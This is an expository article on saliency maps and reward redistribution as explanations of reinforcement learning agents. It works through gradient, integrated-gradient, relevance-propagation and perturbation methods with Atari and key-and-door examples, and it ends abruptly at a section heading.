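# Saliency maps and reward redistribution as explanations of reinforcement learning agents

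## Game-playing agents and the two questions asked about their behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In most modern systems a neural network picks the agent's actions. Nobody can simply read the reasons for those actions from the network's numerical weights, so researchers have built tools to extract them. One family of tools produces saliency maps, which score each part of the network's input, usually each region of a game screen, by how much it influences the network's output, and show the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Another tool, reward redistribution, takes a reward that came late in a game and assigns it to the earlier steps that raised or lowered it. People offer both as explanations of why an agent acted as it did. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary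 and a clear sense of what "why" means.

### Observation, action, reward

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the loop in its usual form. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, here the screen image from an emulated Atari console, and picks one action from a fixed list. The emulator carries out the action and returns a new image and a reward, which is the change in the game score. The loop repeats until the game ends. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

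The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities of actions; π(a|s) stands for the probability of choosing action a in state s. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1 they count in full.

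The return usually can't be known in advance because the game or the policy involves chance, so agents work with averages. The state value V(s) is the return expected from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the return expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

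All of these depend on the policy. For example, picking up a key is worth nothing to an agent that never opens the door (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

### Why Atari, and what the network receives

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into a common test bed. They wanted varied games that posed interesting problems and were made by someone other than the researchers. The last condition guards against experimenters designing tasks that happen to suit their own methods. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that Atari's designers were professionals trying to entertain people.

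The console is also simple by modern standards. Its screen is 160 by 210 pixels, its joystick and button allow 18 actions, and its working memory holds 128 bytes. The emulator could run at up to 6,000 frames per second, against 60 in real play, so an agent could practise for millions of steps in little time. The emulator can also save a game at any moment and restart it from there, which makes it possible to test what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

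In 2013 Mnih and colleagues trained one network design on seven Atari games, using the same settings for each. It beat earlier learning methods on six and an expert human on three. Scores have risen a great deal since, but *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) still describes Atari as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. It also calls the benchmark far from solved, because agents with high scores often rely on narrow visual cues and fail on slightly easier versions of the game. A high score is therefore poor evidence about why an agent acts as it does.

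The network in Mnih and colleagues' system receives screen images, not the console's 128 bytes of memory. A single frame of Pong, a simple table-tennis game, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the researchers gave the network the last four frames. They shrank each one to 84 by 84 grey pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers in total. The network outputs an estimate of Q(s,a) for each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, the researchers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so the estimates refer to these clipped rewards, not to points in the game.

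Hausknecht and Stone (2015) pointed out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that an agent of this kind cannot use anything that happened more than four frames ago. Their alternative takes in one frame at a time and adds a recurrent memory, a layer whose internal numbers carry over from each step to the next. To test it, they blanked out the Pong screen at random on half the steps. The recurrent network still played well, and individual units in its memory layer responded to events that no single frame shows, such as the ball bouncing off a wall.

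Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, also drew saliency maps for a recurrent network. It took one 80 by 80 frame per step, had 256 memory units, and produced both action probabilities and an estimate of V(s). When a network takes four stacked frames instead, the input contains everything on the screen that the action depends on. With a recurrent memory, the action may depend partly on things that left the screen long ago, and Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged that a heatmap over the current frame omits them. Each map must also be drawn for a particular output, because a region of the screen can affect the value estimate without affecting the choice of action.

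### The key-and-door game

In a small example game, nothing the agent does in the first step matters. The agent then comes to a key and either takes it or leaves it. Several steps follow that have no effect on what comes later, and then the agent reaches a door. If it has the key, it receives a reward of 10 with probability 0.8; without the key, it receives nothing. There are no other rewards and no discounting, and the state includes whether the agent holds the key.

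This is a simplified variant of Key-to-Door, a family of tasks used in research on long delays that appears in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018). In the version that *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) uses, the agent has 15 steps to find a key, spends 90 steps picking up apples that give random rewards, and then has 15 steps to open a door for a reward of 10.

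Suppose an agent picks up the key half the time. Its expected return is 0.8 × 10 = 8 with the key and 0 without it, so Q(take) = 8, Q(leave) = 0 and V = 4, which gives advantages of +4 and −4. If training raises the probability of taking the key to three quarters, V rises to 6 and the advantage of taking the key falls to 2, although taking the key still raises the expected return by 8. Even in a game this simple, the question "How much did this action matter?" has more than one reasonable answer.

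### The credit assignment problem

Anyone who has read the rules can tell which step led to the reward of 10 at the door. The agent has only a sequence of screens and actions that ends in the reward, and it must work out how much each action contributed. This is the problem of temporal credit assignment, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. Delay makes the problem hard, and in Atari games the feedback on an action may arrive thousands of steps later. A 2015 version of Mnih's network beat the human standard on 29 of 49 games, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it had more trouble with games that had longer delays.

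There are two basic ways to learn values from experience. Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends, then moves the estimate for each state and action along the way toward the return that followed. The method is unbiased because these returns average to the true value over many episodes, but any single return is noisy. For example, an agent that takes the key gets a return of 10 four times in five and 0 otherwise, but never the true value of 8. The returns have a standard deviation of 4, so the average of 100 episodes is typically off by about 0.4.

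Delay makes the noise worse, because every random event between the action and the end of the episode affects the return. In the version with apples, n apples whose rewards vary independently, each with variance σ², add nσ² to the variance of the return that follows the key, even though they have nothing to do with the key. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as separating an action's effect from luck. To do this, it compares the actual episode with a predicted one in which the agent acts differently but the random events turn out the same.

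Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. After each step it moves the estimate for the current state toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and α is a small step size. A single step involves little randomness, so the update is less noisy. But it is biased, because V(s′) is an estimate, and a poor one early in training.

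The key-and-door game shows how slowly a delayed reward affects the estimates for earlier actions. Suppose there are ten irrelevant steps, all estimates start at 0, α is 0.1, and the agent makes its updates in the order of play. The first time the agent receives the reward at the door, the estimate for standing there with the key rises to 1, and no other estimate changes. In the next episode with the key, a tenth of that reaches the step before. The estimate for taking the key first changes in the twelfth episode with the key, when it rises by one hundred-billionth of a point, although the action is worth 8 points.

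Later episodes add more, but slowly. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that the number of updates needed to correct this bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Many practical methods compromise by using several real rewards before relying on an estimate. RUDDER uses return decomposition, which predicts the return from the whole episode and divides the prediction among the steps.

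### Two questions

Someone who watches the agent take the key and later collect a reward of 10 can ask which parts of the current input produced the action (the input question) and which earlier steps produced the reward (the credit question).

The input question is what pushed the network's output toward "take" at one moment, given the pixels and the contents of the memory layer. Saliency maps address this question. Some use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The credit question is about the whole episode, and its answer depends on the rules of the game and on chance as well as on the agent. Reward redistribution addresses this second question. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) classifies the first kind of tool as feature-level methods and the second as state-level methods, which pick out the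 critical steps of an episode.

Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other. If we freeze a trained network and change the door so that it never gives a reward, the network's computation stays the same, and so does every saliency map of its decision to take the key. But the key's contribution to the expected return drops from 8 to 0.

With the door restored, one network might respond to the picture of the key, while another counts steps in its memory and outputs "take" on the second step whatever the screen shows. Both pick up the key every time and collect 10 equally often, so the credit for each step is identical, but the input question has a different answer for each network. Atari agents could succeed in a similar way, by memorising a sequence of moves, because the games were originally deterministic. Researchers later introduced "sticky actions", random repeats of the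 previous action, which can defeat such sequences.

The network has to output an action even on the irrelevant steps, so a saliency map for the seventh step can be as vivid as any other. Bright patches in that map don't show that the seventh step mattered.

The value estimate, V(s), makes the two questions easy to confuse. V(s) is the network's prediction of future reward, so a heatmap for V(s) shows what influences that prediction, which may be wrong. It is easily mistaken for an account of what brings reward. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work in their area often left unclear which of these it was explaining, and that it never explained outcomes.

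### Faithful and convincing explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For the step-counting network, a heatmap with a bright spot on the key would convince nearly everybody, because a sensible player looks at the key, but it would be unfaithful. A faithful heatmap would show no influence from the screen, and many viewers would probably assume that the method had broken.

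Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would rely on the model when the highlights looked sensible and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection with what the model computed.

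They also think it unproductive to ask only whether a method is faithful. An explanation simpler than the network must lose something, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is, and on which inputs. Measuring this is hard because researchers have to use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

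Accounts of credit can also be convincing but wrong, and checking them requires the game as well as the network. This is easy in the key-and-door game, where the reward is 8 with the key and 0 without it. Nobody has a table of such values for a full Atari game. The nearest substitute is to restore a saved position, make the agent take a different action, and play on from there many times.

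## Gradient saliency and its assumptions about time

The simplest way to answer the input question is with calculus. Take one output of the network, f, such as its score for the action "take", and treat the screen as a list x of pixel values. If each pixel changes by a tiny amount δ_i, the output changes by roughly

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σ_i δ_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the change in the output per unit of change in pixel i, with every other pixel held fixed. Plotting its absolute value at each pixel gives a heatmap. A network with 18 actions and 28,224 input numbers has 18 × 28,224 of these derivatives. They form a table called the Jacobian, with one row per action, so the heatmap is called Jacobian saliency. Estimating one row by changing each input slightly in turn would take 28,224 runs of the network. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole row in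 one backward pass, and this explains much of the method's popularity.

### The Jacobian map in games

Simonyan and colleagues published the method for image classifiers in 2013, and Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought it to game agents. Their network has one branch that estimates the state value and another that estimates the advantages, and it adds the two together:

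Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (the average of A over all actions)

Each branch of the network had its own saliency map. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road ahead, while the advantage map lit up only when a car was directly in front.

One map would not have been enough because, by the formula, the gradient of Q(s,a) contains the gradient of V(s). A region that raises the estimate for every action equally will therefore be bright in the map of any single action, even though it doesn't affect the choice between them. To explain a choice, it is better to differentiate Q(take) − Q(leave), where V cancels out.

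Another problem is that the gradient of an action's probability shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. With two actions, the probability of "take" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score for "take" minus the score for the other action, and dp/dz = p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The map of the probability is therefore about 25 times fainter when the agent is almost certain than when it is undecided, even if the scores respond to the screen in the same way. Most heatmaps are rescaled to full brightness before anyone sees them, which hides this difference.

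The maps are also hard to read. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes them as usually very noisy, and repeats Greydanus and colleagues' criticism that gradients can pick out changes with no physical meaning. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to separate pixels, which the game never produces. When a ball moves two pixels to the left, for example, a few pixels change by a large amount at the same time.

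*Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) nevertheless takes saliency maps as evidence that its network had learned reasonably, because the maps for a shooting game were bright around the monster. These maps are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, since a viewer would expect a sensible player to look there. Finding out whether they are also faithful requires tests such as randomising the network's weights.

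In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) show that some of their saliency maps for Pac-Man gave very high scores to food and ghosts far from the agent. They then altered the features at each distance, across 6,000 game states, and found that altering distant features rarely changed the network's preferred action. A pixel can shift an action's score without changing which action has the highest score.

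### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient can also miss the feature on which the decision depends. Let x stand for how clearly the screen shows a key, with 0 meaning no key at all, and suppose the network's score for "take" is

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises with x until x reaches 1, then saturates, staying at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because making the key slightly clearer or fainter would not change the score. A Jacobian map therefore leaves the key dark, even though the score would fall to 0 without the key.

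In a 2022 chapter on explaining agents through reward redistribution, Dinu and Hofmarcher use this weakness to distinguish sensitivity analysis from contribution analysis. Sensitivity analysis identifies which changes to the input would change the output, while contribution analysis measures how much each part of the input contributed to the output the network actually gave. They favour contribution analysis for assigning credit across an episode, and RUDDER applies it to the steps of a game instead of the pixels of a screen.

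Their example of a contribution formula is gradient times input:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

If f is a weighted sum of its inputs, these shares add up to the output. But in the saturated example, the share is 2 × 0 = 0, the same wrong answer as before. Dinu and Hofmarcher write that contribution methods avoid the drawbacks of sensitivity analysis, but this method shares at least one of them.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, do escape this one. The method starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

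IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the key receives 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole output. In general the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) states that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the integral.

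### What the baseline assumes

The answer of 1 depends on the baseline. With a baseline of x′ = 1, a faint but recognisable key, the gradient is 0 all the way to x = 2, so the key's attribution is 0. Both results are correct, because the first is relative to a screen with no key and the second to a screen with a fainter key. A contribution is always relative to some alternative, and integrated gradients at least require the user to specify it.

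For images, the usual baseline is an all-black picture. A pixel that is black in both the input and the baseline has x_i − x′_i = 0, so its attribution is 0 however much the network relies on it. In the Key-to-Door experiments with value transport, the key was normally black. If the researchers had used integrated gradients with a black baseline, the darkest parts of the key would have received almost no attribution. Gradient times input also gives black pixels an attribution of 0 if black is encoded as 0.

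Chen and colleagues' more basic objection is that an input of all zeros doesn't mean anything in a game. In one version of their Pac-Man, the input was a set of grids that marked the position of each kind of object, so the baseline was a board without walls, food, ghosts or Pac-Man. This state never occurs in the game, so the network was never trained on it and its output there is arbitrary. The same may be true for many of the half-faded boards along the path.

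The choice of baseline matters because of completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, which they think is possible for most image classifiers. But a value network need not output zero for a black screen. If it outputs 5 for the black screen and 8 for the real one, the heatmap divides only the difference of 3 among the pixels and leaves the other 5 unattributed.

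A more meaningful baseline for the key would be the same screen with the key painted out. Only the key's pixels would then differ, so they would share the entire change in the output. But someone has to decide in advance to remove the key, and it is then easier to run the network on both screens and compare the outputs. Maps made by blurring or masking use this idea.

### Passing the output back through the layers

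Layer-wise relevance propagation does without a baseline picture. It starts with the value of the output, which it treats as an amount of "relevance", and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each one supplied:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (Σ_k a_k w_kj + ε)] · R_j

Here a_i is the activity of unit i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The heatmap shows the relevance that reaches each pixel.

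The result can depend on how the network is wired as well as on what it computes. Consider two small networks that both compute the saturating function from the key example for every value of x. Network A has a hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − x) and outputs 1 − h. Network B has a hidden unit h = max(0, x − 1) and outputs x − h. At x = 2, network A's hidden unit is 0, so it contributes nothing to the output and receives no relevance, which leaves x with 0. In network B, the output of 1 is the sum of 2 from x and −1 from the hidden unit. The hidden unit passes its −1 back to x, so x receives a total of 2 − 1 = 1.

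So the same rule gives the key no credit in one network and full credit in the other, although the two networks behave identically. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that lack "implementation invariance", the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical scores. Plain gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it. How serious the failure is depends on the purpose. It should worry anyone who wants to know how the agent's action depends on the screen, because part of the heatmap may reflect only how the network is built.

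### How far back a gradient reaches

All of these methods send something backwards along the connections inside the network, and can go no further than those connections do.

For an agent that takes in stacked frames, a saliency map can reach back only as far as the oldest frame in the stack. Mnih and colleagues had their agent act on every fourth frame in most games, so the oldest of its four stacked frames came 12 game frames before the newest, or 0.2 seconds at Atari's 60 frames per second. The Key-to-Door task runs at the same speed and also shows the agent one frame in four, but the agent spends 30 seconds, or 450 steps, collecting apples between the key and the door. A four-frame stack would cover less than a hundredth of that time.

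A recurrent memory extends the reach. If h_t is the content of the memory at step t and y_t is the output, the gradient with respect to a frame k steps earlier is a product:

∂y_t/∂x_{t−k} = ∂y_t/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} · … · ∂h_{t−k+1}/∂h_{t−k} · ∂h_{t−k}/∂x_{t−k}

There is no fixed cut-off here, but a long product tends to shrink or grow very large. If each step in the memory multiplied the gradient by 0.9, about half a percent would be left after 50 steps. With 1.1, it would grow more than a hundredfold. An old frame can therefore look dark or bright because of how many steps ago it appeared.

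Even if the agent had a perfect memory, backpropagation would not trace its output back through the game itself, because it treats each frame as a fixed input. The frame at step t depends on the previous state of the game, the agent's last action and chance. Tracing the output back to that action through the frame would require the derivative of the frame with respect to the action. The emulator doesn't supply one, and an action such as "take" is a discrete choice that can't be increased by a tiny amount.

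When the agent is at the door with a small key icon on its screen, the gradient of the value estimate can highlight the icon but can't trace it back to the decision, many steps earlier, that put it there.

This is easy to overlook with a recurrent network, because the gradient may well reach the old frame in which the key first appeared. A viewer who sees the key highlighted there might conclude that taking it earned the reward. But the map shows only that the estimate at the door would change if the old frame had been slightly different. If the game had given the agent the key automatically, regardless of its action, the frames, the memory and the map could all be the same, even though the action "take" would have contributed nothing. Telling the two cases apart would require replaying the episode with "leave" instead.

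### What agents use from earlier frames

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do better with a learned mask. They trained a second network to look at the agent's four stacked frames and output a number g between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the frames by g dims or deletes part of the picture. Over recorded stretches of play 64 steps long, the training minimised

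Σ_t γ^t [distance(π(x_t · g), π(x_t)) + α |V(x_t · g) − V(x_t)|] − β Σ_t |1 − g|

The first part keeps the agent's action probabilities and value estimates close to what they were with the full picture. The last part rewards deleting as much as possible, with a strength set by β. The small set of pixels that remains is enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Shi and colleagues call these pixels causes, adapting the economist Clive Granger's idea that a cause is something that helps to predict its effect.

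In Enduro, the masks kept the cars in the two most recent frames and faded the same cars in the older ones. The researchers also blanked out parts of chosen frames while the agent played. Altering any one of the three older frames had little effect on the agent's performance, and altering the newest had more. Performance nearly collapsed when they altered the newest three frames or all four.

The saturating function could explain why single frames seemed so dispensable. Suppose the key appears in all four frames, each contributes 1, and the score is the sum of the contributions up to a maximum of 1. Removing one frame leaves the score at 1, and the gradient is 0 for all four. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give each frame 1/4. Removing all four frames reduces the score to 0. All of these results are correct, but someone who saw only the effect of removing one frame might conclude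 that the agent ignores the past.

Their results for recurrent agents are more surprising. An agent with a recurrent memory that received one frame at a time played badly, and its masks fell mostly on the current frame. This shows that a recurrent network can make little use of earlier frames even when its memory gives it access to them. The finding is limited to the agents they trained, and Hausknecht and Stone's network did use its memory in Pong.

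Shi and colleagues compared their masks with other methods by training new policies on only the pixels each method had selected. In Enduro, the policy trained on their pixels scored 2,903, and the policy trained on the gradient method's pixels scored 819. In the submarine game Seaquest, the scores were 2,517 and 836. The masks evidently keep the information that a player needs. But a new policy may use that information differently from the original agent, so the scores are only indirect evidence of why the original agent acted as it did.

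The method's claim to explain long-term behaviour also needs qualifying. Each term in the sum involves one stack of frames and the decision made from it, so the sum does not account for how a different action at one step would change the screen at the next. Summing over 64 steps combines many explanations of single decisions but does not explain what those decisions caused.

### Maps of predicted reward

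Another approach is to take the gradient of a value estimate with respect to the current screen. The estimate predicts future rewards, so its gradient links the current screen to a delayed reward, provided the network has learned to predict that reward.

In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues tried this on Key-to-Door. Their agent used a discount factor of 0.96 per step, which shrinks a reward of 10 to about a ten-millionth of a point over 450 steps, so an ordinary value estimate should barely respond to the key. Their algorithm uses the agent's memory to get around the delay. When the agent stands at the door and strongly recalls an earlier step, the algorithm adds part of the current value estimate to the reward recorded for that step. Over training, the value estimate in the first room comes to include the reward at the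 door.

They then recorded an episode, computed the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each frame, combined the three colour channels and smoothed the result slightly. The key stood out clearly at both of the time steps they show. They also used one brightness scale for the whole episode. Few heatmaps do this, but it is sensible because a step at which nothing affected the estimate can then appear dark.

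This improves on a map of the action alone because it shows that the network had learned to associate the key with something good. However, the link to the door comes from the training algorithm. The estimate can also be wrong. The researchers warn that the agent sometimes recalls irrelevant steps, and the algorithm then assigns value to them.

Their task also shows that a saliency map of the value estimate may not explain the agent's action. At the door, the best move is to walk forward whether or not the agent has the key, so the policy doesn't have to depend on a memory of the key. An accurate value estimate does, because the reward depends on having the key. If both maps were traced back through the agent's memory, the value map could highlight the key while the action map did not, and both could be faithful.

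A single value also does not show when the reward is expected. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) gives the example of a drone that can go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value of going up is 3.26 and the value of going down is 3.52. These values are close, although one path gives a single large reward at the end and the other gives small rewards along the way.

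His remedy is to have the network output a separate expected reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything after that:

Q(s,a) = q_0 + q_1 + … + q_{N−1} + q_later

Each reward term in Q can have its own heatmap. The gradient of Q is the sum of these terms' gradients, so a pixel that raises an early reward and lowers a later one by the same amount disappears from the ordinary map of Q but appears in the separate maps.

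Towers applied the idea to Atari agents with N = 40. He used Grad-CAM, a related method that uses gradients to weight the feature maps inside the network and produces a coarser map than the Jacobian. On a screen from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the map for the next step centred on the ball. The map for 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks, which makes sense because their layout matters for longer than the ball's current position.

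It is also what any Breakout player would expect, and Towers offers it as an illustration, not as a test of faithfulness. At 15 decisions per second, 40 steps last less than three seconds, and everything later falls into the final term. He acknowledges that this makes very sparse rewards a problem. He also retrained existing agents to produce the extra outputs, so the maps describe the retrained agents, although their scores and action values were similar to the originals. The bricks map shows which parts of the screen influence a prediction about step 40, but it doesn't show which of the 40 actions in between would earn the reward.

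### A current use in robotics

Gradient maps are still used on much larger networks, such as vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to carry information about the target object from the middle layers of such a model to its last layers, and use gradients to check whether it works.

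The model plans several movements at once. Zhao and colleagues average them into one vector, differentiate what is in effect the length of that vector with respect to each pixel, and calculate the share of the total gradient that falls on the object the robot is supposed to handle. The average share rose in all five groups of test tasks. The averaging hides whether the object matters to the first movement or the last. And because the share measures sensitivity, it could rise because the background lost influence, or stay low for an object that the model had recognised with certainty.

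Besides using the gradient, they painted over the object and measured how much the model's internal state near the output changed. The relative change was 0.056 in the original model and 0.087 with their method. Both changes were larger than those from painting over a similar area elsewhere in the image.

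## Saliency from blurring, masking and removing objects

Zhao and colleagues painted over an object to check their gradients, but this technique can also produce a whole saliency map. The researcher alters one part of the image at a time, runs the network again and records how much its output changes. Unlike gradients, these perturbation methods measure the effect of a visible change to the image. The map depends heavily on how the researcher alters the image and which change in the output they count.

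### Blurring one patch at a time

For game agents, the standard version comes from Greydanus and colleagues, whose recurrent agent took in one 80 by 80 frame per step. For each frame I, the method has four steps:

1. Make a blurred copy, A, of the whole frame, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
2. Pick a position and mix the copy into the original around it: I′ = (1 − M)·I + M·A. The mask M is strongest at the chosen position and fades with distance, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
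3. Run the network on I′ instead of I, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
4. Score the position by half the squared change in the output.

The action map and the value map use the same blur but different outputs:

S_π = ½ Σ_a [u_a(I) − u_a(I′)]²

S_V = ½ [V(I) − V(I′)]²

Here u_a is the network's score for action a before the network converts its scores into probabilities. To save time, the researchers computed saliency at only every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the resulting map. That still takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame, while a gradient takes one backward pass. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this extra computation as one reason for using layer-wise relevance propagation instead.

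Greydanus and colleagues preferred the blur to the Jacobian because people can understand what the blur represents. It leaves a single bright pixel on a dark background with only about 2% of its brightness, so blurring the ball in Pong adds uncertainty about the ball's position to the network's input. They describe their score as a rough gradient in one meaningful direction, from the sharp picture to the locally blurred one. They also rejected the older technique of covering a patch with a grey square, because the square adds a colour and edges that the network may respond to.

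Blurring also works better than the gradient under saturation. In the earlier key example, the gradient was 0, but a blur strong enough to erase the key changes the score from 1 to 0, which gives S = ½.

Blurring the middle of a large, evenly coloured area changes nothing, so such areas stay dark in the saliency map even if the network depends on their colour. Squaring the change in output also discards its sign, so a patch that made an action more likely looks the same as one that made it less likely. The game never shows a blurred ball, so blurred frames still differ from the frames used in training, though less than frames with a grey square do.

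The maps were useful for generating ideas. Some partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the maze corridors but not to the ghosts, which they failed to avoid. This led the researchers to examine the rewards and notice that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

### Removing whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed whole objects instead of blurring patches. They stored a small picture of each kind of object, slid it across the screen to find matches, and painted each match over in the background colour. If s is the original screen and s_o is the screen without object o, the object's score for action a is

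w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a)

This method keeps the sign of w. Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if w is positive, because removing it lowers the estimated return, and "bad" if w is negative. The amount of computation grows with the number of objects, which is usually much smaller than 256. The objection to grey squares is also weaker here, since many Atari games have a plain background that hides the patch.

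The words "good" and "bad" are slightly too strong, because w describes only the network's estimate. A more practical limitation is that someone has to list the objects in advance, so the method can't reveal that an agent depends on something nobody listed, such as the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues planted in another experiment. Blurring each part of the frame in turn can reveal such a dependence.

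The best way to alter the image depends on the game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2022 comparison of five perturbation methods. The comparison's recommendation was to first work out which kind of perturbation suits the task.

### Which change should count

Suppose a network scores two actions at 10 and 8, and blurring a patch lowers the scores to 5 and 3. The squared-change score is ½(5² + 5²) = 25, so the patch will be bright. But the first action still leads by 2, and its probability is 0.88 before and after the blur. The patch affects the network's estimate of how good the situation is, but not the choice of action. If masking an object lowered the scores by the same amounts, it would give w = 5, which is equally misleading.

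*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows the problem in a chess position where the engine Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of White's position so much that both earlier methods highlight it.

Their alternative, SARFA, combines two quantities. The first, specificity, is the fall in the chosen action's probability when a feature is removed. If â is the chosen action and s′ is the altered state, then

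P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

The second, relevance, is high when the removal leaves the other actions in the same proportions. To measure it, Puri and colleagues leave out â, convert the remaining values into probabilities P_rem, and compute how far these move:

D_KL = Σ_{a≠â} P_rem(s′,a) · ln[P_rem(s′,a) / P_rem(s,a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

The saliency score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

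S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In the example with 10 and 8, the probability stays at 0.88, so Δp = 0. There is only one other action, so K = 1. The score is therefore 0 instead of 25.

Most of this improvement comes from comparing probabilities. If Greydanus and colleagues had squared the change in probabilities, their action map would also have given 0. They chose the raw scores instead because the maps looked sharper.

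The relevance term has a smaller effect and is more debatable. Suppose three actions are valued at 10, 8 and 8, and removing a chess piece raises only the third, to 12. The first action's probability falls from 0.79 to 0.12, so Δp = 0.67. The probabilities of the other two actions, renormalised to exclude the first, change from 0.5 each to 0.02 and 0.98, which gives K = 0.62 and a score of 0.65. If the removal had instead lowered only the first action's value, with the same Δp, K would be 1 and the score 0.80.

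The first case may not deserve the lower score. The agent would have switched to the third action without the piece, so the piece is part of the reason it didn't choose that action. Puri and colleagues want to know what supports the chosen move, but someone asking why the agent preferred that move to a particular alternative would want this piece highlighted. Chen and colleagues similarly object that attributing the chosen action's score to the inputs does not explain why the agent chose that action over the others.

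SARFA also depends on the scale of the action values. Two actions valued at 1.00 and 0.98 get probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495. If masking an object swapped the two values, the agent would change its action, but the object would score only 0.02. The formula also makes sense only when Δp is positive, so it cannot represent an object that discourages the chosen action. Iyer and colleagues' w would be negative for such an object.

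Puri and colleagues mention other limits. Removing objects cannot show that an empty square mattered, and it can create impossible states, such as a Pong screen without a paddle. Because SARFA removes features one at a time, it can also miss redundant ones, such as two pieces that guard the same square.

### The winning shot in Pong

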